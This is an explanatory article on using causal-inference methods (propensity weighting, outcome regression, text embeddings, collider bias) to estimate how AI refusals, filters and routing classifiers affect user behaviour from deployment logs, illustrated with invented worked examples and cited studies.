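# Estimating the effects of AI safety interventions from deployment logs when user context exists only as text and images

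## What a deployment log records and why raw comparisons mislead

Companies that offer AI systems to the public intervene in how people use them. The model refuses some requests, a filter blocks others, and a monitor may flag a conversation for review. An operator deciding whether to tighten or loosen these interventions needs to know how much harm they prevent and how much they affect ordinary users. The evidence is usually a deployment log, which contains real users' conversations with the system and any safety actions. The operator wants to use this log to estimate the effect of a treatment (the intervention in question, such as a refusal instead of an answer) on an outcome (something measured afterwards, such as whether the user sends another message).

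Raw comparisons mislead because nobody chose at random which conversations would receive the treatment. People who run into refusals differ from people who don't in what they want and how easily they give up, and the log has no column for either. Causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened under a different action, has standard methods for handling such differences when they are recorded in a table, as age or income might be. In a deployment log, any information about these differences is in the text people typed and the images they uploaded.

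### One row

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, follows one real log entry through a whole analysis. A user asked GPT-4 Turbo for the synopsis of an invented episode of the Disney film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused, and the user sent nothing further. For statistical purposes, the row contains little more than the first message, the response, a yes-or-no label for whether the response was a refusal, and a yes-or-no record of whether the user wrote again. If the user had attached an image, it would be stored with the message.

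The refusal label is less reliable than it looks because the log does not include one. Kireyev had a language model read and label each first response, with a second model as a fallback, and the two agreed on 89% of the responses that both labelled. The outcome is also narrow, since any further message counts, even an empty one. It measures continued use rather than satisfaction, and it does not distinguish users who lost interest from those who took the same request to a competitor's chatbot.

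The *Encanto* request comes from WildChat, one of the few large logs open to outside researchers. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built it by giving people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for consent to record their conversations. They released about a million timestamped transcripts, along with the user's country and state, browser version and accepted languages, and hashed IP address. Hashing hides the address but still lets researchers match conversations that came from the same one. About 41% of the conversations went beyond the first exchange. A later release extends to July 2025 and also records the model used, moderation results, and flags for toxic or redacted content (*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, 2026). Its filtered version omits the conversations flagged as toxic. Refusals are concentrated in those conversations, so Kireyev used the access-restricted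 full version.

Other public logs record less. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a release of a million conversations from a free website that required no registration, includes a moderation output for every message but no timestamps or user identifiers. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) contains 200,000 conversations between users and models that accept images, collected between February and September 2024. The site ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent images before the user saw a reply, and the research team removed content showing human faces before release, so the images most useful for studying safety measures are largely missing. About 15% of the conversations use an image that the site supplied through a "random image" button, and such an image carries much less information about the user's purpose than one the user chose.

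### What the row leaves out

None of these logs has a column for the user's purpose, expertise or age. A toxicology student and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence. A log from one site also can't show what a person has done with other chatbots, and even earlier use of the same site is hard to reconstruct. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows WildChat users over time, had to treat each hashed IP address as a person. To remove likely shared networks, it discarded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. These filters removed 677,000 conversations and left about 2.5 million from 1.8 million addresses, or roughly 1.4 conversations per "user". The study treats its user-level results with caution. Zhao and colleagues had already noticed that some people's addresses change in the middle of a conversation.

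An operator knows more about its users when they have accounts. The data for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study done largely inside OpenAI, included each user's date of first use, country, subscription plan and self-reported age in bands of five to seven years. But the sample of about 1.1 million classified messages left out banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and self-reported minors. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but a study of misuse that made the same exclusions would miss many of the people it was meant to examine.

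Even where an operator records age, the entry may be a guess. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the topics of conversation, the hours of use and how long the account has existed. The estimate can be wrong, and it helps decide which treatment the user gets, because an estimate of under 18 switches on extra safeguards.

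### A thousand conversations

A small invented example shows how much a missing column can distort a comparison. In it, a log holds 1,000 risky conversations, meaning those whose first message a moderation system scored as possibly harmful. Half come from casual users, who talk about many things and tend to stay, and half from one-off requesters, who want one thing and leave. The model refuses 20% of the casual users and 80% of the one-off requesters. When it answers, 70% of casual users and 30% of one-off requesters send another message. A refusal lowers each of these two rates by 5 percentage points.

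| | Refused | of whom continue | Answered | of whom continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users (500) | 100 | 65 (65%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| One-off requesters (500) | 400 | 100 (25%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The log doesn't record the type of user, so an analyst sees only the overall continuation rates, which are 33% after a refusal and 62% after an answer. The gap is 29 points, but the true effect is 5 points. The arithmetic is correct, and a log a thousand times larger would only measure the same 29-point gap more precisely.

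A definition of "effect" helps explain where the other 24 points come from. Each conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. The effect of the refusal is Y(1) − Y(0). The model cannot both refuse and answer the same message, so the log shows only one of the two outcomes, and analysts estimate averages instead. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all conversations. The effect on the treated is the mean over only the conversations in which the model refused.

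Of the 500 refused conversations, a fifth come from casual users and four fifths from one-off requesters. If the model had answered all 500, the share continuing would have been 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. Refusing lowered that share to 33%, which is the 5-point effect. The other 24 points, from 62% down to 38%, come from the different mix of users in the two groups and would remain even if the model had answered everyone.

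Type of user is a confounder here because it influences both who receives the treatment and the outcome. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) illustrate confounding with smoking and life expectancy in *Text and Causal Inference*, a review of attempts to measure confounders from text. A person's occupation may affect both how likely they are to smoke and how long they live, so the plain difference in lifespan between smokers and non-smokers, which Keith et al. call the naive estimator, mixes the effect of smoking with that of occupation. Kireyev reports the same pattern as in the invented example in real logs, where the raw gap overstates the adjusted effect several-fold for some models.

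### Adjustment and what it assumes

If the log had the missing column, showing whether each user was a casual user or a one-off requester, we could compare refused with answered conversations within each group. The rates are 65% against 70% among casual users and 25% against 30% among one-off requesters. Averaging the two differences, weighted by each group's share of all 1,000 conversations, gives the average effect. Weighting them by each group's share of the 500 refused conversations gives the effect on the treated. Both are a loss of 5 points because the example assumes the same effect in both groups.

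These averages can differ, so it matters which one a study estimates. Suppose a refusal lowers the outcome by 10 points among casual users and has no effect among one-off requesters. The average effect would still be a loss of 5 points. The effect on the treated would be a loss of only 2, because casual users make up a fifth of the refused. They make up four fifths of the conversations that the model now answers, so extending refusals to those conversations would produce an average loss of 8. An operator considering dropping the refusals needs the 2-point estimate, while one considering refusing more needs the 8-point estimate.

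Two quantities can each replace sorting into groups, and both still work when there are too many kinds of conversation to sort. The first, the propensity score, is the probability of receiving the treatment given the observed context. In the example, it is 0.2 for casual users and 0.8 for one-off requesters. An analyst can weight each conversation by one over the probability of the treatment it actually received. The 65 casual users who continued after a refusal then count five times each, for 325, and the 100 one-off requesters who did so count 1.25 times each, for 125. The total is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The same calculation for the answered conversations gives 350 plus 150, or 50%, so the difference is again 5 points. The second quantity, the outcome regression, is the expected outcome given the treatment and the observed context. In the example, its values are the four percentages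 inside the table. An analyst can use it to predict every conversation's outcome once under refusal and once under an answer. Averaging each set of predictions over all 1,000 conversations also gives 45% and 50%.

The most important assumption here is that no confounder remains once the analyst has fixed the observed context. Among casual users, for example, whatever determined which fifth met a refusal must be unrelated to how readily those users would have continued. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) adds a second condition, overlap, which requires every kind of conversation to have had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If the model had refused every one-off requester, that row of the table would have no answered conversations instead of 100, and the log could not show what such users do when they get an answer. *Causal thinking for decision making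 on Electronic Health Records* (2023) gives a stricter version, in which the propensity score must be at least some fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

Consistency, which is easier to overlook, requires that the outcome logged after a refusal be the potential outcome under refusal. According to the glossary of *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024), this implies clearly defined outcomes. The treatment needs a clear definition too, because a curt one-line refusal and a long apology with three alternatives both count as refusals, and users may react to them differently. Kireyev accepts this variation and interprets the estimate as the effect of the mixture of refusals the model produced. Kireyev also assumes that one conversation does not affect another, which is hard to defend when a user who has just been refused opens a new window and tries again.

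### Why not randomize?

An experiment would make most of this unnecessary. If the model refused a random half of the casual users and a random half of the one-off requesters, the two groups would contain the same mix of people. 45% would continue in one and 50% in the other, and the raw comparison would be correct even if no one knew which type each user was. Online companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, and Kireyev agrees that they are preferable for estimating population effects when an operator can run them.

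Operators often cannot run an experiment on refusals, because one arm would have to answer requests that the policy would refuse, and answering those may do harm. Testing only on harmless requests avoids the ethical problem but excludes most of the conversations in question.

Experiments also cannot be run on past use, so only the logs can show the negative effects of the first GPT-4's refusals in 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the three dated GPT-4 versions that Kireyev analyzed and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which could make the model available again but would not bring back its 2023 users.

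Firms that build a product on someone else's model and reach it only through a programming interface have little control over its refusals, though Kireyev slightly overstates this in writing that they have none. According to Google's *Safety settings*, customers of its Gemini models can set the threshold of a safety filter in five categories, including harassment and dangerous content, and a firm could in principle vary those thresholds at random. But the filters are added to the model's own trained behavior and are off by default, the built-in protections against harms such as those to children are not adjustable, and the interface does not return blocked content. An experiment with thresholds would therefore measure the effect of the extra filter without changing the model's own refusals. Switching to a more permissive provider would not isolate the effect of refusals either, because capability,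 style, speed and price would also change.

A firm could also run a randomized experiment in which it refuses some requests that the model would have answered. This is useful for some purposes, but it estimates the loss from additional refusals (the 8 in the variation above). The operator may have wanted to know the loss from the refusals already taking place, which was 2.

### The missing column

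Without an experiment, the analyst has only the log, which records the user's message but has no separate column for their context. Keith and colleagues distinguish two roles that text can play. It can itself be the confounder, as when the wording of a social media post influences both whether a censor removes it and how much its author posts afterwards. Or it can be a surrogate for something about the person that nobody recorded, as when a researcher tries to infer a smoker's occupation from years of posts. A first message to a chatbot plausibly plays both roles, because its wording can trigger a refusal directly and also gives some evidence of who wrote it and why.

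An analyst has to turn a message or an image into numbers before using it in any of the calculations above. The usual way is to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network produces to represent the content of a text or an image, so that similar contents get similar lists. Kireyev's embedding has 1,024 numbers for each first message. These numbers and a moderation score replace "casual" and "one-off" from the table, and the propensity score and outcome regression become functions of them.

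A user's messages reveal some of their traits, but unevenly. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people stated their demographics, and had a language model infer country, gender and age bracket from the remaining text. On a score where 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Its errors followed stereotypes. It classified half of the women as men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. An analyst who adjusted for these guesses would be comparing like with like for some users but not for others. The model also had more text to work with than a log may provide. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a history, but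 the histories averaged roughly a thousand messages, so 5% is still about fifty, while a row of a log may contain only one. These results also cover only country, gender and age, whereas the casual user and the one-off requester differ in purpose and persistence.

The words and pictures in a single message may sometimes stand in for the missing column "type of user". If the model's decision to refuse depended only on the words in the message, then two users who typed the same words had the same chance of a refusal, whoever they were. The message is not enough if the operator's system used information outside it, or if the embedding dropped a detail that affected the decision.

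## Who or what decides the intervention, and what that decision saw

Adjusting for the text of a message can rest on either of two assumptions about the assignment rule, which is the model, filter or person that decides which conversations receive the treatment. If the text is a full record, it contains everything the rule used, and adjusting for it removes confounding even when it reveals almost nothing about the user. If the text is a trace, a hidden trait of the user influenced the decision and the text contains clues to that trait, so adjustment removes only as much confounding as the clues allow. The two assumptions are easy to confuse because the calculation is the same, but they fail under different conditions.

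### The same messages under two rules

The thousand invented conversations from the previous section, half from casual users and half from one-off requesters, illustrate the difference. Suppose 60% of one-off requesters and 40% of casual users word their request bluntly, and the rest word it mildly. Wording is then weak evidence of which type of user is writing. The log contains the wording but not the type of user.

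| Assignment rule | Raw gap | Gap after adjusting for wording | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 80% of blunt messages and 20% of mild ones | 9.8 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Refuse 80% of one-off requesters and 20% of casual users | 29 points | 28.4 points | 5 points |

When refusal depends only on wording, the refused and the answered blunt messages have the same mix of authors, three one-off requesters for every two casual users. Comparing refused with answered messages separately for blunt and mild wording therefore gives the correct effect. When refusal depends on the type of user, one-off requesters wrote 240 of the 280 refused blunt messages but only 60 of the 220 answered ones. Grouping by wording then removes less than one of the 24 points of bias, although the users and their messages are the same in both rows.

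The economist Arthur Goldberger worked out this distinction in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects* (1972), during a dispute over school programs for disadvantaged children. Critics had argued that such programs would look harmful in a regression because they enrolled weaker pupils. Goldberger modelled a program with no effect and treated the tests before and after it as noisy measures of true ability. If officials enroll pupils whose true ability is below average, a regression that adjusts for the first test wrongly finds harm. When half the variation in that test is noise, Goldberger's equations give a false loss of about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, compared with 1.6 without the adjustment. If officials instead enroll pupils whose score on the first test is below average, the same regression correctly finds no effect, even though the enrolled pupils are still weaker.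 This is because the score fully determines enrollment, so enrollment gives no further information about ability.

Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend this reasoning to any algorithm whose inputs the analyst can observe, provided the analyst can compute its probability of treatment for any input. Among cases with identical inputs, the algorithm's decision is unrelated to what would have happened under either action. The inputs can be images, as with a disease detector that reads the pixels of a scan. Narita and Yata tested the approach on US relief payments to hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which followed a published eligibility formula. In a plain regression, each extra million dollars appeared to let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients, but this estimated gain disappeared after they controlled for the formula.

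### Five interventions sorted by assignment rule

| Intervention | Inputs to the decision | Do logs keep them? | Role of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Message, earlier turns, hidden instructions, memory, model version, sampling settings, chance | The message, usually the version, sometimes the settings | Full record if the other inputs are constant or logged |
| A classifier blocks above a score | Message, classifier version, threshold, exemptions | The message, sometimes the score | Full record, with comparable cases only near the threshold |
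| A classifier routes the request to another model | Message, sometimes the model's draft, access status, classifier version | Operators can keep them all; public logs rarely do | Full record within one access status and version |
| Staff warn or ban the user | Account history, outside reports, judgment | History in part, judgment hardly ever | Trace |
| The user picks the model or mode | Purpose, taste, experience, budget | The choice, but not the reasons | Trace |

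**Refusals.** A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. In a single exchange with no memory, the user's purpose can affect the draw only through the input. This is nearly true of the WildChat data that Kireyev used. WildChat logged the sampling settings of every message, and in each group of conversations that Kireyev analyzed, at least 99.6% ran at the default settings and at least 99.7% came from a single dated version of the model. The website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M gave users a temperature slider but did not record its setting. People who adjust the slider are probably more engaged than those who don't, and temperature can change the chance of a refusal, so the setting could be a confounder.

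A filter that blocks every message scoring above a fixed threshold treats identical messages identically. The text then records everything the filter used to decide, but no blocked message has an identical unblocked one to compare it with, so the evidence has to come from messages just above and just below the threshold. (Goldberger's cutoff had the same problem, which the model avoided only by making the relation between the two tests a straight line.) The score need not measure danger well. Cappelleri, Trochim and colleagues (1991), in *Random Measurement Error Does Not Bias the Treatment Effect Estimate*, used simulations to show that random error in a score does not bias such a comparison, as long as the score alone decides. Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, note that engineers commonly add ad hoc rules, known as business logic, after the model's score. If one of those rules exempted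 large customers, two messages with the same score could be treated differently because of who sent them.

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a system that uses classifiers to route requests between models. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on Claude's outputs), an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This happens in under 5% of sessions. The treatment is therefore a different model's answer together with a notice.

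The route can depend on the account as well as the message. Approved security organizations use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so the same question about a software flaw can be handled differently for them. A log that pooled the two groups would compare security professionals with everyone else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1, after a suspension of more than two weeks, with a new classifier that flags more harmless coding requests. Subscription terms changed at the same time, so July's users may have differed from June's, and an analyst who pools the two periods without including the classifier version risks confounding.

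Anthropic's classifiers can also react to the model's output. The model's draft is then an input to the decision, so the operator has to log it even if the user never sees it. A draft that triggers the classifier might have kept the user in the conversation, and users' reactions to the drafts that got through are a poor guide to how they would have reacted to it. The record may also be short-lived, since Anthropic deletes business customers' traffic on these models after 30 days in almost all cases.

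**Warnings and bans.** Staff who review an account can look at months of conversations, earlier flags and outside complaints, and the latest message contains little of this. Logging the whole history gives a more complete record, but it still leaves out the reviewer's own judgment. Where an algorithm recommends a ban and staff make the decision, Narita and Yata's method treats the recommendation as quasi-random. It compares accounts that had similar chances of a recommendation, and it must assume that a recommendation affects users only through what staff then do.

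**User choice.** When users pick the model, their choices are the assignment rule. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The reader's taste affects both the choice and the rating, but the document to be summarized may show no sign of it. The paper therefore relies on a small randomized experiment and replayed outputs for the causal comparison, and uses the log only to make that comparison more precise.

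### Inputs missing from the log

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) explains when a missing input causes confounding in systems that choose which product or advertisement to show. Ignoring a feature that affects clicks biases the estimate if the system used that feature to choose, but not otherwise.

Many of a chatbot's inputs can meet this condition. The system prompt, the instructions that an operator or app developer places before the conversation, causes no problem if it is the same for everyone. But a log may combine a homework app with strict instructions and a role-play app with loose ones. The same message is then more likely to be refused in one app than in the other, and schoolchildren and role-players may also differ in how long they stay. Memory, the notes that the system carries over from a user's earlier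 conversations, is worse because it brings the user's history directly into the decision. Account tier can also meet the condition if paying customers get different safeguards. Missing images, like those with faces in *VisionArena*, can matter too. If a log keeps the words "who is this?" but not the photo, an analyst can't see what prompted the refusal.

The model version needs particular care because changing it changes the treatment for everyone at once. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) identifies the deployed system that generated the data as the confounder in tests of new recommenders. To handle this, Kireyev estimates a separate effect for each dated version in WildChat. An operator deciding what else to log could start from *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), which lists the prompt, the opening message, the rules for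 responding, the temperature and the document retrieval settings as possible parts of a chatbot's policy.

Work on recommender systems gives some idea of how large the errors from missing context can be. *Handling Confounding for Realistic Off-Policy Evaluation* (Sohoney, Prabhu and Chaoji, 2018) used Amazon's logs to estimate how well new systems would perform, weighting each logged action by one over its estimated probability. Its smallest example has six rows and two context features. With both features, the estimated success rate is 6 out of 6, which is correct. Without one of them, it is 8 out of 6. On real payment data, the estimate was 0.77% below the truth with three sets of features, 31% above it with two and 105% above it with one. In product search, dropping the product category reversed the estimated ranking of two systems, contradicting an earlier A/B test.

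The payment data are also evidence in favor of traces. Customers chose their own payment method, so the recorded features were only clues to their reasons, and the estimate still came within 1% of the true answer. But Amazon knew the true answer and could check the estimate against it. Sohoney and colleagues recommend choosing features by how well they predict the logged action. The three versions had nearly the same average prediction loss (1.301, 1.307 and 1.312), so an analyst without the true answer could easily have accepted a large error.

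Standard checks on the weights can miss the problem. Correct weights should average 1, but Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the weights also average exactly 1 when an analyst ignores the context and estimates the probabilities from overall frequencies. In the original thousand conversations, the model refused half, so an analyst who ignores the type of user gives each refused conversation a weight of 2. The weights add up to 1,000, an average of 1 per conversation, so the check passes even though the gap is still 29 points.

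Merkov and colleagues show how ordinary engineering can create such a gap. In their simulation, a team adds a second feature to its recommender, drops it a day later and retrains the simpler version on that day's log. The retrained system makes worse choices until it can learn from its own log. If an A/B test trains both versions on a shared log, the error lasts as long as the test. A safety team that let account age influence its blocks for a month would create the same problem for anyone who later analyzed that month using only the messages.

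Even when every input is logged, the analyst still has to estimate how the assignment rule responds to them, which is hard because long texts rarely repeat. In *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) warn that adjustment can perform poorly when the inputs are complex and small changes in them cause large changes in the probability of treatment. In their simulations, methods that used the true probabilities had much smaller errors, so they urge companies to record how their algorithms assign treatments. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) consider chatbots and recommenders that choose partly at random. They propose logging at least one item that the system could have shown but didn't, along with how probable it was relative to the item shown.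 These probabilities help only if no later step, such as the business logic Dimmery and Munger discuss, overrides the system's choice.

### Text from before and after the intervention

Even with a complete log, an analyst should adjust only for text written before the intervention. Keith and colleagues explain that the variables in an adjustment must not be effects of the treatment, and later messages can be affected by it. Analysts may be tempted to include those messages because they often reveal more about the user.

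Suppose a user asks which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the model refuses. The user then explains in a second message that they run a school's cleaning store and need to know what to keep apart, and the model answers. The second message is an effect of the refusal, but it also reflects the user's persistence and influences what the model does next.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same first message and the model refuses a random half. Half of the people in each group are persistent and half are impatient. Everyone sends a second message, and then 80% of persistent people and 20% of impatient people send a third, whether or not the model refused. The refusal has no effect on whether people send a third message, and the raw comparison correctly shows 50% in both groups. After a refusal, 80% of persistent people and 20% of impatient people use their second message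 to rephrase the request, compared with 20% of each type after an answer.

An analyst who adjusts for whether the second message repeats the request will find an effect. Among people who repeated it, 68% of those refused and 50% of those answered sent a third message. Among the others, the figures are 32% and 50%. Averaged over all 1,000 conversations, refusal appears to lower the share who send a third message by 5.4 percentage points. The adjustment creates this bias because people who repeat a request after a refusal are mostly persistent, while those who repeat it after an answer are an even mix of persistent and non-persistent people. The second message is a collider, a variable affected by both the treatment and the hidden trait. If the refusal did have an effect that worked through the rewording, adjusting would also hide that part.

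The same mistake can occur when an analyst adjusts for anything computed from the whole conversation, such as an embedding of the full transcript or a toxicity flag that any turn can trigger. Filtering a log by such a flag has the same effect as adjusting for it.

Leaving out the second message also fails if the analyst wants the effect of the second decision too. The model's second decision depended on the new wording, and persistent people are more likely both to reword and to stay. The second message therefore confounds the effect of the second refusal, although it is itself an effect of the first. A single regression cannot estimate both effects because it would have to include the message for one and omit it for the other.

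Epidemiologists face this problem with drugs whose doses doctors change as a patient's condition changes, and their methods treat each decision separately. One method multiplies the probabilities of the decisions taken in a conversation, each calculated only from what came before it, and weights the conversation by one over the product. If the model had a 50% chance of refusing the first message and an 80% chance of answering the second, a conversation in which it did both gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8), or 2.5. The method requires a full record at every turn and a real chance of either decision each time. The analyst also has to specify which sequences to compare, for example two refusals with a refusal followed by an answer, and how to count people who leave before the second decision. Ten decisions with even odds give a weight of 1,024, so a few long conversations can dominate the result.

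Kireyev avoids these difficulties by ending the analysis at the model's first response. A user's first message can still be a rewording of a request the model refused in another window. Adjusting for that message is legitimate because it came before the refusal under study, but the result is then partly the effect of one more refusal on people who have already been refused several times.

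## When an embedding can replace the text or image

Messages rarely repeat, so analysts almost always adjust for an embedding of the user's first message instead of the message itself. An embedding makes different messages comparable by discarding some of their differences. The adjustment still works unless the discarded differences are relevant to the effect, in which case it can fail badly.

### What an embedding has to keep

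*Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) calls an embedding causally sufficient if it preserves enough of the text to identify the effect. In one example, the treatment is including a theorem in a paper and the outcome is acceptance at a conference. Papers on technical subjects are more likely to include theorems and may also have different acceptance rates, so the subject is a confounder. The subject isn't recorded as a variable in the data, but it can be inferred from the abstract. An embedding of the abstract has to preserve the subject but can lose most of the rest, because a feature of the text confounds the comparison only if it helps to predict both the treatment and the outcome.

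Veitch and colleagues built such an embedding by retraining BERT, an early language model, to predict the treatment, the outcome and words blanked out of the text. They included the word-prediction task because people made the judgments in their data, and people respond to what a text means. That reasoning suits conference reviewers but is weaker for refusals, because a neural network produces those, and its output may depend on things a human reader would skip over, such as unusual formatting.

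Their main theorem requires less than the training does. The embedding suffices if it determines either the propensity score or the outcome regression that the full text would give. An embedding can preserve one of these exactly and lose the other entirely.

*Efficient adjustment for complex covariates* (Christgau and Hansen, 2024) defines three conditions that an embedding might meet, and *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) applies them to embeddings from pretrained networks. Let T be the treatment, Y the outcome, W the full text and Z its embedding.

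- Validity: E[E(Y | T = t, Z)] = E[E(Y | T = t, W)] for each treatment t. The average adjusted outcome is the same whether the analyst uses the embedding or the text.
- Outcome-mean sufficiency: E(Y | T, Z) = E(Y | T, W). The expected outcome is the same for each individual conversation.
- Outcome-distribution sufficiency: Y is independent of W given T and Z. The text adds nothing at all about the outcome.

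Outcome-distribution sufficiency implies outcome-mean sufficiency, which implies validity, but neither converse holds. Suppose the outcome is the number of further messages, and some users always send three while others send none or six with equal probability. An embedding that represents both groups identically preserves the mean outcome but loses the difference between their distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome such as Kireyev's, the mean determines the distribution, so the two sufficiency conditions are equivalent.

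Estimating an average effect requires only a valid embedding, and a valid embedding can predict the outcome poorly. For example, in the version of the thousand conversations where the model refuses 80% of blunt messages and 20% of mild ones, the full text might also reveal the type of user. An embedding that preserves only the wording would still be valid, and adjusting for it would give the correct 5-point drop. But it would predict a 41% chance of a follow-up for every refused blunt message, while the full text would predict 65% for casual users and 25% for one-off requesters. Christgau and Hansen prove that, in general, if adjusting for the full text is enough, so is adjusting for any representation that contains the propensity score. Adjusting for the propensity score alone does make the estimate somewhat less precise.

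### The bias as a product of two errors

Real embeddings rarely meet any of these conditions exactly, so it helps to know how much bias a near miss causes. Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, give a formula for it. (DML is debiased machine learning, a way of combining the propensity score and the outcome regression.)

The balancing weight in the formula is the usual weight, one over the probability of the treatment received, with a minus sign if the model answered. In the original thousand conversations, the balancing weight for casual users is 5 after a refusal and −1.25 after an answer. For one-off requesters, it is 1.25 after a refusal and −5 after an answer. The effect is the average of outcome times weight.

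Let g and a be the outcome regression and balancing weight based on the full context, and let g_Z and a_Z be the versions based on the embedding. Then, with unlimited data,

true effect − embedding-based effect = E[(g − g_Z) × (a − a_Z)].

The proof multiplies out the right-hand side into four averages:

- E[g × a] is the true effect.
- E[g × a_Z] is the embedding-based effect. All conversations with the same embedding and treatment share one value of a_Z, and the average of g among them is g_Z.
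- E[g_Z × a] is also the embedding-based effect. The full-context weights turn any function of context and treatment into its average difference between refusal and answer, and g_Z is such a function.
- E[g_Z × a_Z] is the embedding-based effect by definition.

The two middle terms carry minus signs, so the sum is the true effect minus the embedding-based effect.

Because the two errors multiply, the bias is zero if either of them is zero everywhere. The embedding in the wording example works because it preserves the chance of a refusal exactly. It predicts the outcome poorly, but every error in the outcome regression is multiplied by zero.

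### A user type read with 90% accuracy

In the original thousand conversations, the model refuses 20% of casual users and 80% of one-off requesters, and a refusal lowers the outcome by 5 points. Suppose software labels each user's type from the message and is right for 90% of each type. The label is a very small embedding. Adjusting for it means comparing refused with answered conversations separately among the 500 users labelled casual and the 500 labelled one-off.

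| Label | Model's response | Conversations | Really casual | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Refused | 130 | 90 | 52.7% |
| Casual | Answered | 370 | 360 | 68.9% |
| One-off | Refused | 370 | 10 | 26.1% |
| One-off | Answered | 130 | 40 | 42.3% |

The gap is 16.2 points under both labels. The raw gap was 29 and the true effect is 5, so a label that is right nine times out of ten leaves 11.2 of the 24 points of bias in place. So much bias remains because, although only 10% of the users labelled casual are really one-off requesters, they make up 40 of the 130 users in that group whom the model refused.

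The identity should give the missing 11.2 points. Casual users and one-off requesters differ by 0.4 in their chance of continuing and by 3.75 in their balancing weight, whichever response they got. The label-based values are averages over the mix of users in each row of the table, so both errors come from not knowing which type each user is. If a share p of a row is really casual, the product of the errors averages 0.4 × 3.75 × p(1 − p) in that row. p(1 − p) is 0.213 in the two rows of 130 and 0.026 in the two rows of 370, which averages to 0.0748 over all 1,000 conversations. The bias is therefore 0.4 × 3.75 × 0.0748 = 0.112, or 11.2 points.

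Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also write the bias as ρ × C_Y × C_D × S, which separates the part an analyst can estimate from the parts that require judgment.

The scale S is the square root of the product of the outcome variance left after adjustment and the average squared balancing weight, both computed with the embedding. An analyst can estimate S from the log, and here it is √(0.215 × 5.20) = 1.056.

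C_Y measures the error in the outcome regression. Its square is the share of the leftover outcome variance that the discarded information would explain. The true type would explain 5.6% of that variance, so C_Y is 0.236.

C_D measures the error in the balancing weight. Its square is the proportional increase in the average squared weight when the discarded information is included. That average rises 20%, from 5.20 to 6.25, so C_D is √0.20, or 0.45.

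The last factor, ρ, lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely the two errors move together. It is 1 here because a single missing fact causes both. If the embedding dropped one detail that affects only refusals and another, unrelated detail that affects only persistence, ρ could be 0, and the estimate would then be correct despite both errors. Multiplying the four factors gives 1 × 0.236 × 0.45 × 1.056 = 0.112 again.

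### Why good prediction is not enough

The 5.6% shows how little a check on outcome prediction can reveal about bias. Predictions of who continues have a mean squared error of 0.215 when they use the response and the label, compared with 0.203 with the true type. The accompanying bias is more than twice the size of the effect, yet few analysts would worry about that difference in error.

The bias can grow as the outcome predictions improve. Suppose the model refused 2% of casual users and 98% of one-off requesters, and the label stayed 90% accurate. The response would then nearly identify the type of user, so the label-based predictions would be closer to the ideal ones, with an excess squared error of 0.003 instead of 0.012. But the balancing weights would reach 50, and weights estimated from the label would be badly wrong. The adjusted estimate would be a drop of 38.7 points.

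*Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a simulation study of adjustment with text embeddings, recommends choosing between networks by their performance on held-out data, such as their error in predicting the outcome. Following this advice too literally is risky, because an analyst who used only that error would ignore the error in the balancing weight. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend a separate criterion for the weight.

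Neither criterion shows how far the embedding is from the full context. Measuring that distance would require estimating g and a, which means modelling the raw text, the task embeddings are used to avoid. In the example, an analyst who has only the label sees the table without its "really casual" column. The remaining numbers would be the same if the label were always right and refusals really caused a 16.2-point drop.

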